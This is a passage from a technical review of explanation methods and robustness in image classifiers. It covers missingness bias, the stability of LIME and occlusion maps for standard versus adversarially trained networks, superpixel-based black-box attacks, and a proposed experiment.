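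Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the wrong labels were related to the original ones, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's new labels mostly had little relation to the original ones. ViT-S's new labels tended to be more closely related, for example "sea slug" instead of "flatworm".

They named this distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a network predicts each class before and after removal:

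$$\mathrm{bias}(f)=\sum_c p'_c\,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of unaltered images that the network assigns to class c, and $p'_c$ is the share after removal. Suppose a network labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". If removing regions changes the split to 20% "tumour" and 80% "healthy", the bias is 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.19. If the split stays the same, the bias is 0.

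A network can have a bias of 0 and still make wrong predictions. One that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" in every prediction would score 0, so the bias can't replace the accuracy curve.

### The filler or the missing region?

If a network changes its label when a grey square covers a dog's face, it may depend on the face, or the square itself may disrupt the classification. A tester can separate these explanations by using the same filler to cover an equally large region that shouldn't matter. If accuracy falls by 40 points when grey covers part of the dog and by 35 points when it covers an equal area of background, only about 5 points are due to hiding that part of the dog.

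Jain and colleagues ran a version of this control. They removed patches in order of saliency, measured as the average value of a gradient map in each patch. ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the filler caused the changes. The control isn't perfect, because saliency is only a rough guide to relevance and a network may use the background to recognise an object.

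Naseer and colleagues ran a similar test without hiding any part of the photograph. They shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224 × 224 image, leaving 67% of the image black. ResNet-50's accuracy was 5.4%, and DeiT-S's was 62.9%. The black area may not account for all of ResNet-50's errors, because shrinking also makes objects smaller and less detailed, and the experiment did not test small photographs without the black area.

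Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they filled the removed regions with the average ImageNet colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. It also hides less, since a person can often still tell roughly what a completely blurred photograph shows.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* nevertheless recommends blurring, along with inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible content. It acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on the best way to erase part of an image. Both fillers look more natural than black but can leave or create evidence about the object. For example, if an inpainting network restores a missing ear, the classifier can still use the ear to identify the object.

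Retraining is another way to make the filler less strange. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, and many more patches could then be removed before its predictions changed than with the original network. This shows that a convolutional network can handle black patches if it is trained on them. It doesn't show which parts of an image the original network relied on, because the new one may also have learned to use more of each image.

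The matched-background control is the most useful of these because it tests the original network and leaves the filler unchanged. Together with the retraining result, it suggests that the filler causes much of a standard ResNet-50's fragility. This fragility still matters in practice if real images contain regions like the filler, for example when part of a camera sensor fails. It also makes region removal a poor way to find out which parts of an image the network uses.

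### Removing tokens instead of pixels

Convolutional filters need a complete grid of pixels, so any removed region has to be filled in. A vision transformer turns each 16 by 16 pixel square into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position, and it can work with any number of tokens. To remove half of an image, Jain and colleagues deleted 98 of the 196 tokens and let the transformer classify the rest. Superpixels don't line up with the squares, so they deleted every token that a removed superpixel touched, which hides slightly more of the image than the superpixels cover.

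The architecture explains part of the improvement. ViT-S had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for it, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. When they removed 50 SLIC superpixels from images that had more than 130, ResNet-50 again showed strong bias and ViT-S much less.

Deleting tokens seems to cause some missingness bias, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that it causes none. Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on three sets of medical images. On one of them, the bias was 0.170 when missing patches were blacked out and 0.150 when the transformer ignored them. The bias may remain without a filler because a network that detects signs of disease is more likely to predict "healthy" when less of the scan is visible. Retraining on images with missing patches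 brought the bias below 0.03 on all three sets.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that takes much less computation and leaves the network unchanged. It multiplies the network's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the labels for altered images match those for the originals. On the image set where ignoring the missing squares barely helped, this reduced the bias to 0.009. The raw scores therefore often still contained evidence for the right label, even though the wrong class scored highest.

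### LIME with eight fillers

LIME scores regions by hiding them, so missingness bias can distort its explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. They used 1,000 altered images per explanation and treated each of the 196 patches as a region. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two sets of top-scoring patches using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

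Two random sets of 20 patches would share about two, giving a similarity of about 0.05. The sets from ResNet-50 agreed only slightly more than that. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling, but an explanation that depends this heavily on an arbitrary colour isn't much use. The explanations for ViT-S were perfectly consistent across colours because deleting tokens doesn't involve choosing a colour, so this consistency isn't evidence that they are right.

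To find out whether the explanations reflected what the networks used, Jain and colleagues removed the top-scoring patches and counted how many predictions survived. A good explanation should make predictions change quickly. For each network, they compared four explanations:

- LIME's explanation of that network
- LIME's explanation of another network with the same architecture but a different random seed
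- LIME's explanation of the other architecture
- a random ranking of the patches

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Removing any patches did so much damage that the test could not be used to distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, its own explanation worked best, followed by the explanation from the network with a different seed. The random ranking and ResNet-50's explanation had little effect.

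When the researchers repeated the test on a ResNet-50 trained with missing patches, its own explanation did best. LIME can therefore produce informative explanations of a convolutional network, provided the network can handle the images LIME feeds it. Results with superpixels were similar, although removing random superpixels affected ViT-S more than removing random patches did, probably because the superpixels were larger.

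### Pixel-robust networks with missing regions

No published experiment appears to compare standard and pixel-robust versions of the same network when random patches or superpixels are removed. In the closest test, which is supplementary, Jain and colleagues removed patches from the input of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, the radius Bansal and colleagues also used. They report results in line with their main findings, so training against pixel noise didn't eliminate missingness bias. But they compared this network with ViT-S, not with a standard ResNet-50, so the test doesn't show whether the training reduced or increased the bias.

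The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Turning half of an image's superpixels grey typically moves it about 23 times as far from the original as the pixel-wise training allows. Pixel-robust networks also rely more on shape, so the false edges that black squares add may mislead them. Naseer and colleagues found that networks trained to rely on shape, using repainted photographs, were considerably more vulnerable to adversarial patches. However, one of these networks, which followed shape 93% of the time, had a clean accuracy of only 52.5%, so its vulnerability may come from poorer classification in general.

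The missing comparison would take little compute because it needs no training. A researcher could take photographs that both versions label correctly, apply identical masks with several fillers, and add matched background regions as a control. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error of each accuracy would be at most half a percentage point.

### Noise that follows superpixels

Superpixel-shaped noise with a limit of 4/255 is a pixel-wise test, because the superpixels only restrict which images in the L∞ ball the attacker may use. With unlimited time, an attacker who could change each pixel separately would do at least as well as one limited to superpixels.

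Dong and colleagues accepted this restriction to make their noise harder to remove or detect. They used SLIC to divide the photograph into superpixels, and altered only the salient regions because noise in the background was less useful. Their attacker can see the network's gradients. For the shift $\delta_k$ that all pixels in superpixel k share within one colour channel, the gradient is the sum of the pixels' own gradients:

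$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k}=\sum_{i\in k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

If four pixels have gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2, the gradients sum to 0, so shifting all four pixels by the same small amount does not change the loss. An attacker who chose the sign of each pixel's shift separately could raise the loss by about 10ε, where ε is the size of the shift. If the gradients are 3, 3, 2 and 2, either attack can raise the loss by about 10ε.

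Grouping can therefore make an attack weaker, but smooth noise survives image processing better than fine noise. Dong and colleagues report that their attack remained effective despite the restrictions and was much more robust to defences based on image processing. It was also harder to detect with steganalysis, which looks for messages hidden in images. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, using more superpixels makes an attack stronger but less resistant to image-processing defences.

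### Attackers who see only the outputs

Grouping pixels is more helpful to an attacker who can't see gradients and must rely on the network's output probabilities. Testing the 150,528 values in an image one at a time would take as many queries, and most single changes would barely affect the output. Changing a whole region tests many values with one query.

The choice of region matters because the effects of changing different pixels can cancel. Suppose a region contains 196 pixels and the loss is equally sensitive to each. If all the gradients have the same sign, changing every pixel by the same amount in one colour channel has 196 times the effect of changing one pixel. If the signs are random, the typical effect is √196 = 14 times as large. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to the same part of an object, so their gradients may be more likely to have the same sign.

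Oe and colleagues tested this idea by varying how compact and evenly coloured the regions were. With 500 queries per image on a pixel-robust ResNet-18, their attack succeeded most often when the regions were both. They built Superpixel Attack on this result:

1. Add 4/255 to every pixel value and record the loss.
2. Divide the image into about four superpixels.
3. Pick one superpixel and one colour channel, and reverse the sign of the noise there.
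4. Keep the change unless the loss falls.
5. After trying every combination, divide the image into about four times as many superpixels and continue.

The attack needs about 1,021 queries to work through 4, 16, 64 and 256 superpixels, with three channels each. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it therefore almost completes the stage with 256 superpixels of about 196 pixels each.

Oe and colleagues tested 19 ImageNet networks, nearly all of them robust to pixel-wise changes, on 5,000 photographs. With 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack raised the error rate by an average of 2.10 percentage points more than the best of four existing attacks, which change rectangular regions. With 100 queries, the average difference was 1.65 points. Superpixel Attack outperformed the other attacks on all 19 networks at 1,000 queries, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers used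 only one random seed.

The gain looks small partly because the error rate includes photographs that the network misclassifies before any attack. For one pixel-robust ResNet-50, the error rate was 46.96% under the best existing attack and 50.16% under Superpixel Attack. This network is probably the RobustBench one with a clean accuracy of 64.02%, which misclassifies about 36% of unaltered photographs. If so, the existing attack added about 11 percentage points of error and Superpixel Attack added about 14, almost 30% more.

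But AutoAttack, which can also use gradients, reduces that network's accuracy to 34.96%, while Superpixel Attack reduces it only to 49.84%. A tester who used only superpixel noise would overestimate the network's robustness to pixel noise by about 15 percentage points.

The results show little sign that pixel-robust networks are especially vulnerable to superpixel noise. With 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack's gain on the only standard network tested was 2.64 points, within the range of 1.28 to 3.34 points for the pixel-robust networks. With 100 queries, it was 2.52 points worse than the best existing attack on the standard network but better on all the pixel-robust ones. One standard network is too few to tell whether that difference would appear on others.

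SPARC, a method by Ho and colleagues, needed far fewer queries. It made a standard Inception v3 network mislabel 99.6% of 1,000 photographs that the network had originally labelled correctly. SPARC used an average of 72 queries, including those used to find the important superpixels by hiding them. Of the five pixel-wise attacks in the comparison, the one with the fewest queries needed 383.

The changes had an average L2 norm of only 2.6, but some could be far larger, because SPARC first works within an L1 budget of 20 and, if that fails, an L2 budget of 20. These figures therefore don't give a robust accuracy for a norm ball of radius 3. Ho and colleagues also didn't test any pixel-robust networks. Nor did they try attacking the superpixels in random order, so their success rate doesn't show that hiding superpixels found the right ones to attack. Whether hiding can find them is doubtful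 for a convolutional network with missingness bias.

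## Comparing explanations of standard and pixel-robust classifiers

Without a direct test of pixel-robust networks on images with missing regions, the main evidence comes from explanation methods that hide regions. Bansal and colleagues studied how much an attribution map changes when the user changes a setting that shouldn't matter, such as a random seed. They tested both standard and pixel-robust networks, so their results are also evidence about whether robustness to pixel noise extends to patches and superpixels.

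### Four networks and 1,735 photographs

Bansal and colleagues compared standard and pixel-robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained the pixel-robust GoogLeNet at an L2 radius of 3, using the method of Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who had already trained the pixel-robust ResNet-50. The pixel-robust versions were less accurate on clean images, at 50.94% against 68.86% for GoogLeNet and 56.25% against 75.59% for ResNet-50. Every test used the same 1,735 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that all four networks label correctly.

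The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in three ways:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the two maps rank the pixels. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.
- The HOG correlation compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. (HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients.)
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Identical maps score 1.

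### Gradient maps under noise

In the first test, Bansal and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the pixel-robust networks than for the standard ones. The ratio is so large because the standard networks' maps before and after the noise were almost unrelated. A rank correlation can't exceed 1, so their average must have been below 0.03. The difference in SSIM was smaller. On a photograph of a goblet, SSIM was 0.22 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.74 for the pixel-robust one, and 0.47 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.81 for the pixel-robust one.

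If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise has an L2 norm of about 39, thirteen times the training radius. The result shows that a gradient map can stay fairly steady on images far outside the training ball, but because the noise is random, it doesn't show that the networks are robust at that distance. We therefore can't predict from distance alone how a grey patch will affect an explanation.

SmoothGrad maps also varied less with the number of noisy copies averaged for the pixel-robust networks than for the standard ones. Bansal and colleagues compared maps averaged over 50 noisy copies with maps averaged over 100 to 800. The SSIM between them was above 0.96 for the pixel-robust networks, compared with 0.64 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.79 for the standard ResNet-50.

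Averaging can also hide a difference between networks. As SmoothGrad averaged gradients over more noisy copies of each image, the standard ResNet-50's maps became up to 1.4 times more similar to the pixel-robust ResNet-50's plain gradient maps. A user who looked only at these maps might conclude that the two networks work alike, although faint noise makes only the standard one misclassify images.

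### Why adversarial training steadies gradients

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out what controls the steadiness of a gradient map in a network with a single layer. Its score is $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where w holds the weights and H is a smooth curve. The gradient map is then $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and for any two images x and x′

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

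The map changes slowly if H is nearly straight and the weights are small. Halving the weights reduces the bound to a quarter.

Adversarial training has a similar effect on a deep network. Close to an image, the loss behaves much like a linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights. Training against small L2 changes therefore penalises the gradient's L2 norm, and training against small L∞ changes penalises its L1 norm. An L1 penalty tends to push small values to zero, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain why adversarial training concentrates gradient maps on a few pixels. The L2 penalty shrinks gradients without favouring zeros, so the explanation applies less directly to the networks in the 2020 study.

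A gradient can be small and still change direction quickly. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, tested this more directly by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest adversarial example they could find. On ImageNet, the two gradients differed by an average L2 distance of 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for one trained at an L2 radius of 3. Part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients. The researchers cannot have scaled the gradients to length 1, because two vectors of that length can differ by at most 2. They argue that the gradients of a pixel-robust network point more directly towards the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes.

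All of this concerns images close to the original. Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, connect gradients to occlusion with an approximation:

$$f(x)-f(\bar x)\approx -\nabla f(x)\cdot(\bar x-x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the image with the patch in place. If the score curves at a constant rate, the approximation's error grows with the square of the distance between the original image and $\bar x$. A 29-pixel grey square moves the image about 4.2 times as far as the training radius, so the error is about 18 times as large as at that radius. Steady gradients would also give steady occlusion maps if the approximation held for large patches. Because of this error, a network can have steady gradients around a photograph and still react unpredictably to the patch.

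### Blurred regions chosen by gradients

Meaningful Perturbation, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2017, combines the two approaches. It hides regions, as occlusion and LIME do, but uses gradients to choose them. The method looks for the smallest area that removes the evidence for a label when blurred. In the mask formula, z is now a blurred copy of the photograph, and each mask value can lie anywhere between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully blurred):

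$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|m\|_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\Phi(\bar x,\tau))\big]$$

The first term keeps the blurred area small. The second, total variation, keeps the mask smooth. The third is the class score, averaged over small random shifts τ of the blurred image. The mask that minimises the sum is the attribution map.

The search takes 300 gradient steps by default, but it settled after about ten with the pixel-robust networks. Bansal and colleagues show one photograph of a couch for which the standard ResNet-50's mask kept changing throughout a 450-step run, even turning noisy again after it had seemed stable, so the explanation depended on the step at which the user stopped.

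Different random starting masks also produced more similar maps on the pixel-robust networks than on the standard ones. SSIM was 0.957 compared with 0.741 for GoogLeNet, and 0.948 compared with 0.722 for ResNet-50. However, the pixel-robust networks' maps were slightly less accurate at locating the main object, with an average error of 0.288 compared with 0.239 for GoogLeNet, and 0.293 compared with 0.265 for ResNet-50.

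### No consistent gain for sliding patches and LIME

For the sliding grey patch, Bansal and colleagues compared maps made with a 29-pixel square to maps made with squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. In another test, they compared maps made with a 53-pixel square to maps made with squares of 52 and 54 pixels. For LIME, they divided each photograph into 50 superpixels and compared the map from one random seed with the maps from four others.

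The table gives the average SSIM for each test, with the standard version first and the pixel-robust version second.

| Method and setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.642 → 0.965 | 0.785 → 0.978 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.741 → 0.957 | 0.722 → 0.948 |
| Sliding patch, size changed by one pixel | 0.922 → 0.989 | 0.963 → 0.989 |
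| LIME, random seed | 0.586 → 0.713 | 0.555 → 0.672 |
| Sliding patch, sizes from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.621 → 0.654 | 0.824 → 0.687 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that pixel-robust networks did not give consistently steadier maps for the sliding patch or LIME under all three similarity measures. Their explanation, which they call a hypothesis in the supplement, is that the networks resist pixel-wise changes but not the patch-wise or superpixel-wise changes that these methods make.

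The preprint by Bansal and colleagues and the conference version contain the same SSIM figures. In its list of main findings, the preprint limits the benefit of pixel-robust networks to the settings of "some attribution methods". The conference version drops this limit, but the last row of the table shows that it is necessary.

The LIME result is less negative than the hypothesis suggests. SSIM rose by 0.126 for GoogLeNet and by 0.117 for ResNet-50. With 1,735 photographs and scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of each average can't be more than 0.012, so these gains aren't due to the choice of photographs. Bansal and colleagues report no significant difference for LIME in the supplement's text, but they note in a figure caption there that the pixel-robust networks' maps were more consistent under SSIM. Neither of the other two measures clearly improved. One of them, the HOG correlation,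 was high for every network. Bansal and colleagues think this is because every LIME map of a photograph contains the same superpixel outlines, whatever the scores inside them.

Still, the size of the gains fits a weaker version of the hypothesis. Adversarial training closed about 90% of the gap between the standard network's SSIM and a perfect 1 for SmoothGrad, 81% to 83% for Meaningful Perturbation, and only 26% to 31% for LIME. When the patch size changed a lot, adversarial training closed 9% of the gap for GoogLeNet and widened it for ResNet-50.

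These percentages come from only two pairs of networks, each trained once. Another training run could give a different result for ResNet-50 in particular.

### Changing a setting is not changing the image

Bansal and colleagues tested their hypothesis about how the networks respond to altered images by varying the settings of explanation methods. They did not report how often each network's predicted label stayed the same when a patch or superpixel was missing, which would have been a more direct test.

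Low similarity between sliding-patch maps from very different patch sizes is partly due to geometry, because the map changes with patch size even if the classifier is ideal. Suppose a classifier recognises a ball 19 pixels wide, and its score drops whenever the patch covers any part of the ball. With a 5-pixel patch, the patch positions that lower the score span a region 19 + 5 − 1 = 23 pixels wide. With a 53-pixel patch, the region is 71 pixels wide and has more than nine times the area. Bansal and colleagues saw this growth with a tennis ball on a blank background. When they enlarged the ball to 84 pixels, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps because they hid too little of it.

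The one-pixel test removes most of this effect. A 52-pixel square and a 53-pixel square with the same top left corner differ only in an L-shaped strip of 105 pixels. If the filler differs from the photograph by 0.25 in that strip, the two altered images are about 4.4 apart in L2 norm, compared with 19 for squares of 29 and 53 pixels. A distance of 4.4 is not far above the training radius of 3, and both pixel-robust networks gave steadier maps. Robustness to small changes seems to help even when the image already contains a large grey square.

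Meaningful Perturbation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because its maps became much steadier even though it alters whole regions. This may be because its search follows gradients, which adversarial training makes steadier, or because blurring a region is a milder change than greying it out. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but its results show that a method can hide regions and still benefit from pixel-wise robustness.

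A LIME map can be stable across random seeds even if the network's prediction is not robust, and a robust prediction can have an unstable map. If a network's score always fell by 0.8 when the dog's face was hidden, whatever else was visible, the prediction would be extremely sensitive to losing that region, but LIME would give the face the same coefficient with every seed. If the score instead stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 under every mask and depended on complicated combinations of regions, the prediction would be robust, but the LIME map may change with every seed because Bansal and colleagues divide each map by its largest value, which magnifies small differences.

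### How much LIME varies between seeds

We can calculate how much a LIME coefficient varies with the random seed. Suppose LIME shows each superpixel with probability one half in each of N altered images. A given superpixel is then visible in about N/2 of them and hidden in the other N/2. Its coefficient is roughly the difference between the average scores of the two groups, once the fit has accounted for the other superpixels. If the remaining scatter in the scores has a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), and the standard error of the coefficient is

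$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With σ = 0.2, the estimated error is about 0.018 for 500 samples and 0.013 for 1,000. Halving the latter would take 4,000 samples. The true error is somewhat larger because LIME's closeness weights reduce the influence of some samples.

The seed only decides which masks enter the sample. The size of σ depends on the network, because a classifier returns the same score each time it receives the same image. The scatter comes from the part of the score that a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce. For example, suppose the score for "dog" is 0.9 if the face and the body are both visible and 0.1 otherwise. The best linear fit gives each of them a coefficient of 0.4 and a constant of −0.1:

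| Visible | True score | Linear fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Only one of them | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The fit is always wrong by 0.2, so σ = 0.2. If the face and the body contributed separately, the linear fit would be exact, σ would be 0, and all seeds would agree. The filler also affects σ. If black squares make a standard ResNet-50 predict "crossword puzzle", as reported in the work on missingness bias, the effect of hiding one superpixel depends heavily on how many others are black.

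The same example shows how the similarity measures can give different results. Suppose the other 48 superpixels have no effect on the score. With 1,000 samples, the two important coefficients are near 0.4 for every seed, and the other 48 are random, at about ±0.013. The ordinary correlation between the coefficients from two seeds is about 0.97, but the rank correlation is only about 0.1 because the order of the 48 irrelevant superpixels is random. A similar effect may be why LIME's gain was visible in SSIM but not consistently in the other measures.

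The error in a rescaled map depends on σ relative to the largest coefficient. An error of 0.013 is 3% of a coefficient of 0.4, but about a third of a coefficient of 0.04. The pixel-robust networks could therefore have higher SSIM because their superpixels contribute more independently, or because one superpixel stands out more. Neither would show that the prediction stays the same when regions are removed.

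LIME is unstable on tabular data as well as photographs. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied LIME, SHAP (which also tests combinations of present and absent inputs) and DeepLIFT (which passes contribution scores backwards through the network) to the same neural network. LIME and SHAP had much lower robustness scores than DeepLIFT, and the paper's main analysis excludes both.

### Confidence and the scale of the maps

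Pixel-robust networks are less confident than standard ones, even on photographs they label correctly. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi et al., 2022) reports an average confidence of 0.78 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.49 for the pixel-robust version. For ResNet-50, the averages are 0.89 and 0.56.

This matters because occlusion maps record changes in probability, and a probability close to 1 is hard to move. Suppose a patch reduces the log-odds of the correct label by 1. For each network at its average confidence, the probability then falls as follows:

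| Network | Probability before | Probability after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| GoogLeNet, pixel-robust | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

For the same amount of lost evidence, the map for the standard ResNet-50 is much fainter than the map for the pixel-robust one. The maps for the two GoogLeNets are about equally strong.

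Faint maps can get a high SSIM whether or not their patterns agree. Leaving brightness aside, SSIM for one window is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+C}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+C}$$

where a and b are the scores of the two maps in that window, and the constant C prevents division by a number close to zero. For maps that run from −1 to 1, C is usually 0.0036. If the scores in two unrelated patterns have a standard deviation of 0.2, their similarity is 0.0036/0.0836, or about 0.04. If the patterns are ten times fainter, it is 0.0036/0.0044, or about 0.82.

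Bansal and colleagues rescaled the LIME and gradient maps to a common maximum, but not the sliding-patch maps. The standard ResNet-50's high score of 0.824 across patch sizes may therefore come partly from maps that were nearly blank. The pixel-robust version's lower confidence would make its maps stronger and the differences between them easier to detect. This would explain why similarity fell for ResNet-50 and barely changed for GoogLeNet, though only rescaled maps could confirm it. Rank correlation ignores scale, and they found no significant gain across their three measures, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit because of the maps' scale.

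LIME's rescaling only partly removes the effect of confidence. If every score halved, the coefficients and σ would halve too, leaving the rescaled map unchanged. But the curve of probability against log-odds flattens near 0 and 1, so two regions can contribute separately to the log-odds and still interact in the probability. A less confident network might have smaller interactions, and steadier LIME maps, for this reason alone.

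Bansal and colleagues also report that the accuracy scores of maps were on average 2.4 times less variable for pixel-robust networks. Two of these scores, Deletion and Insertion, depend on the network's confidence. Deletion averages the class probability while blanking out pixels, highest-scored first, and Insertion averages it while adding pixels to a blank image in the same order. Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score, and advise against using Deletion or Insertion to compare networks that differ in confidence.

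LIME explanations were no more reliable for the pixel-robust networks than for the standard ones, judging by how much the Insertion score varied across seeds. The score's standard deviation was 0.046 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.043 for the pixel-robust one, and 0.042 for both versions of ResNet-50. But the average score was more than a third lower for the pixel-robust networks, so the standard deviation rose from 8% to 11% of the average for GoogLeNet and from 6% to 9% for ResNet-50.

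### Later evidence

Nourelahi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2020 study, compared standard and pixel-robust versions of five architectures by measuring how well maps from nine attribution methods located the main object. The pixel-robust networks did significantly better with gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with methods that hide or blur regions, including LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. The 2020 study found a similar split between the two groups of methods, but in the steadiness of the maps rather than their accuracy. Meaningful Perturbation's maps were much steadier for pixel-robust networks but not significantly better at locating the object.

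Occlusion maps give mixed results on medical images. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of skin lesions at several L2 radii. Adversarial training made the gradient maps sharper and concentrated them on the lesion. Occlusion maps made with 50-pixel patches were incoherent for networks trained at radii of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, but located the lesion well at 4.5. The good result at a single radius might be a coincidence. The researchers judged the maps by eye, on a few photographs, and did not measure whether the maps stayed the same when the settings changed.

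Najafi and colleagues compared gradient, occlusion and DeepLIFT maps for X-rays of bone fractures with regions that a clinician had marked. They concluded that pixel-robust networks give explanations closer to the clinically relevant areas. But their standard network was less accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 93.5% compared with 97.6% to 99.2% for the five pixel-robust networks, and this difference in accuracy may explain the better maps.

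The most recent replication of the gradient result comes from Bhusal and colleagues. They trained standard and pixel-robust networks on three sets of small or medium-sized images, then compared maps for 1,000 test images per set, using only images that all their networks labelled correctly. When they added Gaussian noise that left the label unchanged, the pixel-robust networks' gradient maps had a higher SSIM than the standard networks' maps on all three sets.

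However, a second measure, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores, so lower values are better. For gradient maps, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, but the ratio is hard to interpret here because adversarial training is meant to keep the raw scores steady. If the change in the map halves while the change in the scores falls to a third, the ratio rises by 50%, even though the user sees a steadier map.

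The choice of measure also matters for standard networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues attacked the explanations of standard networks with changes of at most 2/255 that did not alter the predicted label. For a ResNet-50 on skin images, the gradient maps before and after the attack had an SSIM of only 0.29. Their agreement was 0.75 on a measure that allows highlighted pixels to move within a neighbourhood.

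The 2022 review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes adversarial training as a way to make explanations more robust. The evidence supports this well for gradient maps, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 stability tests for LIME and occlusion. Bhusal and colleagues list LIME and SHAP among the methods for which the effect of adversarial training remains unclear.

### An experiment that would decide

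Running standard and pixel-robust networks on the same images, with the same superpixels or square patches hidden by several fillers, would test the hypothesis about predictions. To explain the LIME results as well, a researcher would need to keep differences in confidence and sampling noise out of the comparison:

1. Take several standard and pixel-robust networks of the same architecture, each from a separate training run, and choose photographs that all of them label correctly.
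2. Match the networks' confidence by dividing each network's raw scores by a constant chosen to give the same average confidence on the unaltered photographs. This doesn't change any label.
3. Record how often each network keeps its label, separately for small and large hidden areas.
4. Fit LIME to two separate halves of the masks, and add masks until the two maps agree closely for every network, for example with a correlation of 0.99. Record σ and the number of masks this took.
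5. Once sampling noise is negligible, change the filler or the segmentation and measure how much the maps change, after rescaling them all in the same way.

With 500 photographs, four networks and 20,000 masks per photograph, each combination of filler and segmentation would require 40 million classifications, which would take less than six hours at 2,000 images per second. If σ is 0.2, the coefficients estimated from each half of the masks would have a standard error of 0.004.

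If the pixel-robust networks keep their labels no more often than the standard ones in step 3, the hypothesis is right about predictions. If they keep them clearly more often, the hypothesis is wrong, and the weak results for LIME and the sliding patch need another explanation, which step 4 could supply. If the pixel-robust networks have a smaller σ relative to their largest coefficients, the SSIM gain in the 2020 study came at least partly from less sampling noise. If the maps still differ between fillers after the two halves agree, the cause is how the network responds to the filler, and more samples won't help.

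## Measuring whether an explanation survives changes of pixels and regions

Bansal and colleagues measured how much an attribution map changes when the user changes a setting of the explanation method. Testing whether an explanation survives a change to the image itself requires a different measure, which depends on the kind of change. For faint noise on all pixels, researchers compare the attribution maps before and after the noise is added. For regions, they can test the prediction directly by showing the network only the regions the explanation selected, adding a few others, and checking whether the label stays the same.

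### Which altered images to compare

A common measure for small pixel changes is sensitivity, the largest L2 distance between the explanation map for an image and the maps for nearby images with the same label. Lower values mean steadier maps. A tester can only try some of the nearby images, so the measured value may be too low.

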